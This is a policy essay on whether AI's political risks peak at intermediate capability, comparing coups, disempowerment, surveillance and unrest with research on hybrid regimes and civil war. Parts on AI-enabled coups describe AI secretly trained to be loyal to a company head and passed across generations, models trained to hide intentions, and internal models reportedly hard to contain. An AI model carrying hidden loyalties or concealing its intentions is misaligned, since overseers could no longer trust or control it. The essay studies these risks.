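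### Why rulers share power

Elites gave ordinary people the vote largely because they needed something in return, according to von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a literature review in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's second conference. Leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they extended political rights, and most European laws on universal suffrage passed around the time of major wars. Wars were expensive, and people who paid higher taxes for them demanded a say. Industrial employers later needed educated workers. Von Knebel finds much less support for the idea that elites extended the vote because they feared armed citizens, since gun ownership and democracy are only weakly related across countries.

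If this history is right, automation weakens each of these reasons. An army of drones needs few recruits, and an automated economy needs few educated workers. AI could also remove an old weakness of dictatorships. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy from the centre, but a government with advanced AI might.

The evidence is suggestive at best, because democracy is young, there are few independent cases, and mass armies, industry and the vote arrived at about the same time. Oil states offer a partial test, since a government funded by oil needs little from its taxpayers. The Gulf monarchies have become rich without becoming democratic, and von Knebel cites evidence that oil-based economies are more likely to return to authoritarian rule. But Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so needing citizens less is not enough to end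 a democracy whose institutions are already strong.

Institutions also face threats other than AI. Von Knebel notes that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, when AI had replaced hardly any soldiers or officials. If the trend continues, it will be hard to tell how much AI contributed.

### Coups without soldiers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could let one person or a very small group take over even an established democracy.

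The first is open loyalty to a leader. A head of state often formally commands the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to want military AI to follow orders. Developers might train it to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first. They could do this without anyone planning a coup, and a crisis or an arms race could rush them into it.

AI could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. The head of an AI company could tell its internal AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors. By the time an army bought and tested a system, the loyalty might be several generations old. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions, but in 2025 Davidson and his co-authors considered this deception basic and easy to discover.

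The third way is exclusive access. If a few people had access to far better AI than everyone else, they could use it to hack military robots, design weapons or plan a more conventional seizure of power. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

An example shows how much can depend on the people who might refuse an illegal order. Suppose the order needs the cooperation of 20 officers, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. The table shows how that chance changes as AI replaces some of the officers. All the figures are invented.

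| Officers replaced by AI | Nobody refuses, if the AI always obeys | Nobody refuses, if the AI has a 95% chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 35% | 2% |
| 15 | 59% | 3% |
| 20 | 100% | 5% |

If the AI is obedient, the danger rises with each officer replaced, and fastest at the end. The last column assumes that all the AI officers run the same model and make the same decision, so twenty copies provide only one check. Even so, one reliable check is better than twenty weak ones. Human officers' decisions aren't independent either, because they watch what the others do. If an army started with obedient AI, the danger would keep growing unless the army later switched to AI that reliably refused illegal orders, in which case the danger would follow an inverted U.

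Davidson and colleagues expect the danger of a coup to grow as AI becomes more capable and as governments and armies use more of it. They don't claim that the danger peaks at middling capability. They want safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help a coup, and they warn that a successful one could lead to lock-in.

One of their proposed safeguards is to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks this can't be the main defence. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he points out that a human official can go home, read the news and realise what their task is part of, while an AI on a classified network sees little beyond the task. He also doesn't want AI systems to decide for themselves to leak secrets, although he thinks Edward Snowden's leaks were good for American civil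 liberties.

These positions are partly compatible, because an AI can refuse a plainly illegal order without leaking anything. But the last column of the table is optimistic, given Barak's point about context. An AI can only refuse orders it recognises as illegal, and a careful plotter would divide the plan into steps that each looked lawful.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose their influence without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that elections are only the most visible reason democratic governments serve their citizens. The need for citizens' labour, taxes and military service may matter even more. Officials also soften the law by using their own judgment when they apply it.

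A series of reasonable decisions to adopt AI could remove the pressures that make governments respond to their citizens. A tax office automates because it is cheaper, and an army automates because its rival has. As a growing share of revenue comes from companies that employ few people, the government has less reason to pay for schools or worry about strikes. People can still vote, but politicians lose less by ignoring them between elections, and people who eventually object have fewer ways to make the government listen.

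In this argument, the danger keeps growing as AI improves, because keeping a person in a job that AI could do becomes more expensive, which strengthens the incentive to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible. The intermediate stage would then be the last period in which people could change course, and things would get worse after it.

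*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar process but presents it as a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible outcome. One precedent it gives is the samurai, Japan's best swordsmen, who were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles and lost their place in society once the state no longer needed them. But the peasants became more useful to the state, because someone still had to fire the rifles. Fully autonomous weapons would replace soldiers without needing another group of people to take their place.

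Carvalho also expects the power to strike to move from workers to AI companies. If an economy depended on a few companies' systems, those companies could do as much damage as a national strike by cutting off access. So even if ordinary people lose their leverage, governments may still face unelected companies that can refuse to cooperate.

### Laws written for human officials

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor", where the state and society are both strong and neither overpowers the other. A state that is too weak can't keep order or protect rights, and one that is too strong becomes despotic. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

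AI could make a state more despotic by letting police watch every camera continuously, instead of checking the footage after someone reports a crime. Police could then enforce every law to the letter, although legislators wrote many of those laws expecting officers to use discretion. In 2022, for example, Tesla had to recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which it had learned from human drivers. Police usually don't punish drivers for this, and perfect enforcement would seem draconian, though Bullock and colleagues think it might also push legislators to fix bad laws.

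On the other hand, AI could help people and companies avoid the state. Criminals could hide money in financial structures too complicated for investigators to follow, and billions of AI agents could produce more activity than regulators could track. In *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond imagined AI accountants eroding tax revenue and AI-written lawsuits overwhelming the courts, until private companies took over much of what governments do. He assumed the US government would barely adapt, so his scenario is more a warning about failing to adapt than a prediction.

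Whether a country stays in the corridor depends on how the state's power changes relative to society's. Suppose the two start equal, and the country stays in the corridor as long as neither is more than twice as powerful as the other. If AI makes the state 50 percent more powerful every year and society 25 percent more powerful, the state's relative power grows by 20 percent a year, and the country leaves the corridor in a little under four years. If both grow by 50 percent a year, the country stays in the corridor however capable the AI becomes.

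The danger is therefore not tied to a particular level of AI capability. It could peak at intermediate levels if institutions eventually catch up. Bullock and colleagues compare AI to the printing press and the industrial revolution, which also upset the balance before states adapted. But the danger could also return with each new generation of AI that favours one side, and a country that became fully despotic might be unable to reverse the change.

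Barak gives a reason to expect a bad period before institutions catch up. He says that US legislators and courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI, and that existing law doesn't anticipate what AI can do, such as identifying anonymous people or making high-stakes decisions about millions of people at once. He worries that if the government told AI tax inspectors to go after its opponents, they would never leak, complain or resign.

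His remedy is to give overseers strong AI too. An AI monitor could read every document an agency produced, and its memory could be wiped afterwards, so a government might let it see secrets that no outside person could. If overseers got such tools, the danger would be greatest while only the executive had them and would fall afterwards. But the executive would probably have to agree to let the monitors in, and a government with something to hide would have good reason to refuse.

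### Backlash while people still have leverage

In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht is more concerned about what people will do while they still have power. His example is American dockworkers, whose union helped defeat a plan to automate the country's ports, although rival countries had already automated theirs and the economy as a whole would have gained. AI threatens the jobs of a much larger group, many of them well-paid professionals who are used to being heard.

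People who keep their jobs may also be frightened by how quickly the world is changing, and Leicht thinks neither governments nor technology companies have enough public trust to reassure them. Politicians could turn this fear against AI or against unrelated scapegoats. Accidents could quickly turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power. In countries without leading AI companies, people might lose all faith in their governments.

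This is the clearest argument that danger peaks at intermediate AI capability. Dockworkers can block automation by striking only while ports still need their labor. Resistance is likely to be strongest when many people feel threatened but employers still need them, much as rebellion in a half-democratic state needs both grievance and opportunity. Leicht adds that superintelligence wouldn't necessarily repair the damage, because broken institutions and supply chains could keep its benefits from reaching people for years.

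However, unrest can lead to better institutions rather than catastrophe. Carvalho points out that the industrial revolution brought upheaval and the threat of socialist revolution, and that advanced economies built welfare states to prevent such a revolution. If people get angry only after employers and governments no longer need them, their anger may not lead to reform. A backlash during the intermediate stage, while people are still needed, might therefore be useful as well as dangerous.

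### Will AI spread slowly enough?

All of these arguments assume that AI replaces people faster than institutions can adapt. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a new capability, turning it into useful products, and getting organisations to change how they work. They expect the last step to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the jobs around them.

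Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, and they think many people will have jobs supervising AI. If they are right, courts, legislatures and unions will have years to respond to each change. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI "normal" doesn't mean they think it is unimportant.

In November 2025, they clarified the limits of this view in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. So they disagree mostly about how soon such systems will arrive.

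There is good evidence that governments adopt AI slowly. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that tested an AI system for detecting fraud. The system identified firms that inspectors confirmed were fake, but the department acted on the results slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so. AI companies adopt AI much faster, as Anthropic's rapid handover of research to Claude shows.

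Slow diffusion is a strong objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose argument depends on AI replacing people across the whole economy. It is less reassuring about coups, which may need only one company or a small part of one army to automate early. Uneven diffusion could even be worse than fast diffusion if the executive branch adopts AI in two years and the courts take twenty.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

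In early 2026, the US Department of War, which was already using Claude, clashed with Anthropic over who decides what a military AI may do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. Anthropic's contracts did not allow the department to use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar terms, and Anthropic refused.

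On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer later told an appeals court that the government usually reserves this label for companies from adversary countries. The lawyer also said that a department that disliked Claude's terms could choose not to buy it.

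Hegseth had used two different laws, so two courts heard the challenges and reached different results.

| Date in 2026 | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Blocks one designation for the time being | |
| April 8 | | Declines to suspend the other designation |
| August | Rules for Anthropic | |
| September 25 | | Rules for the government, 2-1 |

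The rulings don't strictly contradict each other. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government told the appeals court the designations were "distinct agency actions". The California court found that the designation it reviewed was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under the other law.

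Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

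The Pentagon dispute is an example of the power to refuse moving from people to a company. Soldiers can refuse to carry out mass surveillance, but software does what its makers and its contract allow. Davidson and colleagues recommend putting rules against misuse into government contracts, but the dispute shows that a company that insists on such rules can suffer serious consequences. Limiting AI to "any lawful use" also gives little protection if Barak is right that the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do.

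The government also has a reasonable case, because nobody elected Anthropic to set military policy. The appeals court accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and a general who had read about secret loyalties might well agree.

Both sides argued their case in court and judges ruled within months, so the dispute does not amount to institutional collapse. But the executive moved faster than the courts. The 180-day deadline for removing Claude expired in early September, about three weeks before the appeals court ruled on whether the designation was lawful. The dispute is weak evidence about when the danger peaks, because it is a single, unresolved case about limits that a company chose for itself.

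### Models the public can't use

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that AI companies were already using new models internally for months before releasing them, and didn't have to tell the public what those models could do. That September, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are useful, but independent access to the models would reveal much more.

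In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer think the companies can safely release their strongest models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

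A delay of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. Suppose the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months. If a company releases its models after a three-month delay, its internal models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as its public models can. If the length doubled every month, the same delay would allow the internal models to complete tasks eight times as long.

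The Axios report supports part of the argument about exclusive access, because a few companies do seem to have much stronger AI than everyone else, including most of the officials who are supposed to oversee them. But it doesn't show that only a few people have it. Many of the employees who spoke about the models evidently know what the models can do, and some were willing to tell a reporter, so the old protection still works. It would be much weaker in a company where AI did nearly all the research and only a few executives knew what the newest model could do.

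Holding models back can also be the responsible choice, since releasing a model that nobody can control would be worse. But the safest policy for a dangerous model concentrates access to it, so reducing one danger increases the other. Both dangers grow as the models get stronger.

### Whom does the public trust?

A new institution needs the public to accept its right to decide, and many people don't think AI companies have that right. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center (2024) argues that a few people at a few companies are making a choice about AGI that belongs to the public. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that change could come faster than political institutions can adapt and erode trust in democracy. Both are arguments that offer no data on public opinion.

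In a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, 59 percent of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. The AI experts Pew surveyed were only slightly more confident.

Trust in national governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In Pew's 25-country survey, published in October 2025, 89 percent of adults in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent in the United States and 22 percent in Greece. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to do so, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. The United States and China lead in AI, and the European Union builds much less of it.

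These surveys can't show that AI has weakened anyone's trust, because Americans distrusted their government long before. They also measure confidence more than legitimacy. People can expect a regulator to do a poor job and still accept its right to make rules. But the figures suggest that a new American regulator couldn't count on public goodwill just because people distrust AI companies, because they distrust the government about as much.

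## How far do findings about states carry over to AI?

Leicht's argument about dockworkers resembles the usual explanation of civil war in half-democratic states. Parallels like this tempt people to treat the record of those states as evidence about AI.

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas lists 55 things people have compared AI to, including electricity, nuclear weapons, a brain and a slave. He warns that every analogy highlights some features and hides others, and that another analogy is always available.

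Analogies between quite different things can still be useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that the comparison can supply concepts, show which past mistakes to avoid and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A plan that locks in one country's lead in AI could fail for the same reason, even though the technologies differ.

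Forecasting requires a closer match. It needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that the frequency of an outcome among them is a fair estimate of its chance in the new case. Past hybrid regimes are a reasonable reference class for the next hybrid regime, but a poor one for AI's intermediate stage.

| | Research on civil war | Intermediate AI | Problem for the comparison |
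|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | How democratic a country is | How capable AI is | The ends are safe for different reasons |
| Outcome | Armed conflict in one country | Global catastrophe | Countries can recover, but the world might not |
| Units | More than 150 countries | One world | Nobody can calculate a frequency |
| Time scale | About 15 years for an average hybrid regime | Months to decades | Some causes of war may be too slow to matter |
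| Far endpoint | Established democracies | Settled advanced AI | Only the democracies exist |

### The two scales

Even if risk followed an inverted U for both states and AI, evidence for one curve would not be evidence for the other, because the endpoints would be safe for different reasons. An autocracy can avoid civil war by suppressing its opponents, while weak AI is safe because it can't do much. People in a democracy can vote out a bad government, but advanced AI would have to be safe for some other reason.

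The two arguments also have different weak points, since it is doubtful that hybrid regimes are more dangerous than full autocracies, while for AI it is hard to show that risk later falls. Evidence from states would be most useful for showing that later fall, but it applies only if a world with mature AI resembles an established democracy. Researchers know that established democracies are peaceful from decades of observation, which they don't have for mature AI.

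Countries also move up and down the democracy scale, which lets researchers compare long-standing hybrid regimes with new ones. AI capability has only risen, and quickly, so nobody can tell whether a given level is dangerous in itself or because AI has only just reached it.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) takes a more hopeful lesson from history, pointing out that earlier transitions, from writing to the internet, were disruptive but became governable as new norms and institutions emerged. This is good evidence about ordinary disruption but poor evidence about extinction, because a transition that had killed everyone would have left no one to study it. The paper makes a similar distinction, treating AI's typical effects as governable while recommending strong precautions against the worst ones.

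### One world, many countries

Suppose one theory puts the total risk of catastrophe in the intermediate stage at 5 percent and another puts it at 20 percent. If humanity gets through safely, someone who had considered the theories equally likely should end up only 54 percent confident in the first, because the chance of getting through was 95 percent under the first and 80 percent under the second. With 150 separate worlds, the expected number of catastrophes would be about 8 under the first theory and 30 under the second, and it would usually be easy to tell which was right.

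We can't estimate the risk of an intermediate stage of AI by borrowing a ratio from the civil war studies, because nobody knows the baseline risk to multiply. Hegre and colleagues found that hybrid regimes had about four times the risk of civil war that democracies had. If a settled world with advanced AI had a risk of 0.1 percent a year, four times that would be 0.4 percent, but if its risk were 2 percent, the result would be 8 percent.

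However, AI will spread through many countries with different institutions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that AI will affect all countries in much the same way. Jedlička thinks the European Union may absorb job losses better than the United States because it has stronger traditions of workers' rights and social security. Researchers could use such differences to study unrest and repression, though not global catastrophe. The countries won't be fully independent cases, since many will use models from the same few companies.

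Applying research on unrest and repression to AI requires much less analogy, because a half-democratic state that adopts AI is still a half-democratic state. Whatever made it prone to conflict before will remain, and the question is whether AI adds to those causes or weakens them.

It is uncertain how long those causes will have to take effect. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) conjectures that governments will have less time between credible evidence of a dangerous AI capability and its deployment than they had to negotiate past arms treaties. It acknowledges that the past intervals are measured while the future one is a guess. If the time is short, slow causes of war will matter less. The nationalist coalitions that Mansfield and Snyder describe seemed to take seven to ten years to produce wars, whereas a coup or a preventive attack can happen within weeks.

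Political conflict can also begin before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people expecting transformative AI, whether or not it has arrived. A takeoff that lasts months could therefore follow years of political conflict over it.

### Grievance: who loses from the new technology?

In *Rapid Economic Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rapid economic change causes instability whether it makes a country richer or poorer. He was answering officials and scholars who expected growth to bring stability and keep communism out. But even if every period of rapid growth had been unstable, something else happening at the same time could have caused the instability. More recent studies deal with this problem better, and they suggest that instability depends heavily on who gains and who loses.

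The closest precedent for automation is the Captain Swing riots, the largest wave of unrest in English history. From 1830 to 1832, farm workers and craftsmen burned barns, attacked officials and broke threshing machines in more than 3,000 incidents. Threshing grain by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much.

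Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, found that among 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 26.1 percent of those with threshing machines and 13.6 percent of those without. To check that the machines caused the difference, they compared parishes with different soils. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines. Those parishes also had fewer riots, although they had been no calmer before 1830.

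The evidence is convincing about the direction of the effect but not its size. The soil method implies that each extra machine caused about 6.5 riots. At that rate, the roughly 600 machines in the data would account for some 3,900 riots, more than actually occurred. The records probably missed most machines, so each recorded machine represents several. Caprettini and Voth found newspaper advertisements mentioning machines in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked one.

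Threshing machines had about a third as much effect on riots in parishes near manufacturing towns, where workers could find other jobs, as elsewhere. This comparison doesn't use the soil method, so it is more tentative. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth argued that welfare systems matter more as technology destroys more jobs, whether the cause is threshing machines or robots.

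A larger body of research examines how changes in the world price of a country's exports affect conflict. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) combined 46 natural experiments, in which prices changed for reasons outside the producing region's control. On average, price changes had no effect on conflict, because higher crop prices reduced it and higher oil prices increased it.

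The usual explanation is that farming needs many workers, so higher crop prices give people better-paid alternatives to fighting. Oil needs few workers, so a higher price mainly makes the oil more worth fighting over. Blair and colleagues estimate that a 190 percent rise in coffee prices in the 1990s cut attacks in the coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 percent. The crop result is less secure than the oil result, because the estimated effect shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed the true effect to differ between studies.

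AI could resemble either commodity. If it makes ordinary workers more productive and better paid, it should reduce unrest, as higher coffee prices did. If it replaces them and the income goes to the owners of data centres, it will be more like oil. The comparison with oil is imperfect, though, because rebels can steal oil from a pipeline and sell it, but they could do little with a captured data centre without electricity and skilled staff. They would gain more by capturing the government that taxes or controls the data centre.

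### Opportunity: can people still act?

Mobile phones make it easier to organise a protest. Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, compared phone coverage with protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012. Phones helped people mobilise only during economic downturns, when they had more to complain about and less to lose by taking part. This supports the idea that unrest needs both grievance and opportunity.

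AI can also take the opportunity away. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China and found that police bought more facial-recognition AI after local unrest. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

To test whether police AI reduced unrest, Beraja and colleagues looked at weather that usually makes unrest more likely. Such weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. AI bought by other parts of government made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems were responsible. They caution that China's stability doesn't come mainly from AI.

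Surveillance is the clearest way AI could reverse the civil war finding. A government with good surveillance could let people meet and publish while identifying anyone who started to plan a revolt. People would still have grievances but less opportunity to rebel, so there might be less civil war and more repression. But China already had a capable state before it bought these systems, and a weak government might not be able to use them as effectively.

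### Factions, state capacity and threatened elites

Jedlička thinks AI could divide society into hostile blocs. An "AI-loyalist" bloc would include AI companies and everyone whose job depends on them, and an anti-AI bloc would include people who had lost work or independence. But disagreement about a technology falls well short of factionalism. If opinions about AI cut across existing party lines, they could even weaken the old factions.

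AI could also make existing divisions more dangerous. *Democracy as a Security Asset* (Merkel, 2026), a review for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, finds moderate to strong evidence that security threats make people in polarised countries more willing to accept violations of democratic norms. If people see AI as a security threat, it could have the same effect.

Merkel also reports that a country's ability to withstand cyberattacks depends more on how well its government works than on whether it is democratic. The evidence is still limited, but the finding is notable because an organisation that promotes democracy commissioned the review to examine democracy's security benefits. State capacity also mattered in England in 1830, when the army put down the Swing riots, special courts passed 252 death sentences, and there was no civil war.

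Bullock and colleagues argue that AI could either strengthen a state or overwhelm it. Which effect is stronger will probably differ between countries. AI can reduce unrest if it helps governments to pay benefits promptly to people who lose their jobs, but it can increase unrest if the jobs disappear before governments can use it this way.

The remaining cause is elites' fear of losing power. In the interview *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) says that about half of all autocracies became more repressive after opening their economies. He argues that leaders cracked down on the opposition to reassure powerful insiders, who feared newly rich outsiders. AI could threaten insiders in the same way, since it creates new fortunes quickly.

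But AI could also free a leader from having to please the old elite. Kaire sees signs of this in China, where Xi Jinping has brought the AI sector closer to his inner circle and may be creating a new elite that depends on him. He thinks no one knows yet how far this will go. This shift could make a coup by the old elite less likely, or provoke one from people who think they are about to lose their chance.

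### Defining the middle without mentioning danger

The research on crop prices had a measurement problem much like the one James Vreeland found in the Polity index. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, asked why an earlier study found that crop prices had little effect on full-scale civil wars. That study regularly updated the mix of crops in each country's price index. Political trouble can change what a country exports before a war begins, so the index could partly reflect the trouble itself.

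Using data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, Ciccone found that a typical rise in commodity prices (one standard deviation) cut the chance of a new civil war by about 30 percent if he held each country's export mix fixed. When he let the mix change over time, the effect was not statistically significant.

Claims about AI can have the same problem. People often describe the intermediate stage as the time when AI is powerful and institutions are losing control of it. Losing control of something powerful is most of what "dangerous" means here, so the claim that this stage is dangerous is partly true by definition. Defining the stage only as the time before governance has settled is better, but any disaster could then count as proof that governance hadn't settled, which would make advanced AI under settled governance safe by definition.

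Suppose ten countries use the same AI to the same extent, and two of them happen to have riots over it. An analyst who calls a country "intermediate" when its institutions are losing control might classify only those two as intermediate. Every intermediate country would then have riots and no other country would, even though all ten were at the same stage of AI use.

A better measure would record only what AI can do and what people let it do. For capability, researchers could list the main kinds of paid work and give each a weight, *w*, equal to its share of all wages in a fixed year. They would then estimate the share of each kind, *a*, that AI can do as well as a person at no greater cost:

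capability = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + …

In this invented example, AI's abilities are the same in both years.

| Kind of work | Share AI can do | Share of wages, base year | Share of wages, five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Care and teaching | 10% | 35% | 45% |
| Manual work | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| **Capability score** | | **40.5%** | **27.5%** |

The weights should be held fixed, which keeps the score at 40.5 percent. Updating them lowers it to 27.5 percent because office workers have lost their jobs, and those job losses are one of the things that might cause unrest.

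Researchers need a separate score for AI's authority, such as the share of loan approvals, benefit claims and software changes that take effect without a person's sign-off. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's research and development is a rough measure of this for one company. A scandal could make people take decisions back from AI, so researchers should use the score from before any trouble began. They should measure the strength of courts, regulators and tax offices separately, because they also want to test the effect of weak institutions.

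The intermediate stage could then mean scores between, say, 20 and 80 percent. Those limits are arbitrary, and Jones and Lupu's work on civil conflict suggests studying the whole scale instead. A fixed list of jobs will also go out of date. Maas calls a related problem "governance misspecification", in which a legal definition stops matching the purpose of the law. One of his examples is the American export controls of the 1990s, which defined "high-performance computers" as if computers would hardly improve. Researchers could publish a second score based on an updated list and check whether their conclusions depend on which score they use.

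### Capacity and factionalism, or position on the scale?

The most promising lesson from research on states is that state capacity and factionalism matter at least as much as a country's position on the democracy scale. The evidence that they matter more is good but incomplete. Signs of a weak government help explain why hybrid regimes have more conflict than autocracies, but not why they have more than democracies, and the evidence on factionalism is partly circular.

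That weaker version carries over fairly well to riots, coups and repression, because AI would cause them through governments and parties that political scientists already study. The effects of threshing machines and mobile phones also depended on the society that adopted them. Anyone judging a country's political risk from AI would do well to consider whether its courts and benefit offices work and whether its parties will accept losing an election, as well as how capable the latest model is.

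The lesson does not carry over to AI that acts against its developers' wishes. Such a system's capability directly affects how much harm it can do and how well people can check its work. Good courts and moderate parties might help a country regulate its AI companies earlier, but they would not make an uncontrollable model safe. The civil war studies offer no evidence about how likely such a model is or at what level of capability it would be most dangerous.

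## In what order, and how fast, should AI governance be built?

If competent courts and officials protect a country at least as much as its position on the democracy scale does, it seems sensible to build them before doing anything that could cause unrest. Political scientists have argued over this advice for decades. *How Democracies Emerge* (Carothers, 2007) traces the argument to the late 1990s, when several writers reacted against enthusiasm for spreading democracy. Fareed Zakaria warned that newly elected leaders from Peru to Kazakhstan were restricting rights and abusing power. Amy Chua argued that introducing elections and free markets together leads to ethnic conflict in countries where a minority dominates the economy. Mansfield and Snyder contributed their data on war.

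### Institutions before elections?

Mansfield and Snyder (2007), in *Exchange*, advise countries to build a working bureaucracy and the basis of a sound legal system before holding mass competitive elections, where possible. In their account of nationalist politics, they add a free press to the list, because voters need a way to check what politicians tell them about foreign enemies. They think the wrong order can lead to bloodshed soon afterwards and can also create illiberal movements strong enough to block democracy for a long time.

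Thomas Carothers, who studies democracy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the sequencing "fallacy". In *How Democracies Emerge*, he argues that it overestimates how willing and able autocrats are to prepare a country for democracy. An independent court can rule against the ruler, and honest officials can refuse to enrich the ruler's friends, so most autocrats have good reason not to create either, and waiting for them to do so can mean waiting forever. Carothers also thinks the advice overestimates how much the United States can influence the order in which other countries reform.

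Carothers would introduce the main elements of political competition gradually, starting now, rather than rush into elections. *The Debate on “Sequencing”* (2007) summarises the exchange that followed, in which Carothers complained that Mansfield and Snyder had misdescribed his position and left his main points unanswered. Sheri Berman rejected the idea of a correct order, because today's successful democracies each took a different and often tumultuous path.

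The two sides disagree less about the ideal order than about who would carry it out. South Korea and Taiwan built capable states under dictatorships and then became democracies without a civil war, as Mansfield and Snyder would hope. Many other dictatorships have lasted just as long but built little state capacity. The statistics don't resolve the disagreement, partly because Mansfield and Snyder's index of institutional strength is a poor measure of the quality of courts.

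The Arab Spring shows how hard it is to separate order from speed. *Theories of Democratic Change Phase III* (Dresden, Flores and Nooruddin, 2019), a review for the US Agency for International Development, contrasts Tunisia with Libya, which it treats as a case of rapid democratisation. But both countries held their first free national election about nine months after Tunisia's dictator fell and Libya's died. Libya was in a second civil war by 2014, while Tunisia avoided civil war. Tunisia had a functioning state administration and Libya had almost none, which fits Mansfield and Snyder's argument about institutions. Even so, Tunisia's better start did not secure its democracy, as its president took sweeping powers in 2021.

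### The same dispute about AI

Applied to AI, Mansfield and Snyder's advice would be to hold back much stronger systems, or at least their use in government and the armed forces, until regulators can test them and courts can handle the disputes they cause. Carothers would reply that the AI companies and governments that would have to build these institutions are also the ones the institutions would restrain, so a delay would give them time to build but no reason to do it. He would instead favor imposing modest binding duties now and adding to them.

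Postponing elections leaves the old regime roughly as it was, but AI keeps improving while a country waits for a perfect regulator before passing an AI law. Waiting for ideal institutions is therefore even riskier for AI than Carothers thinks it is for democracy, unless someone can also pause AI development. His doubt about American influence applies to AI too, since the US government can slow its own companies much more easily than it can slow China's.

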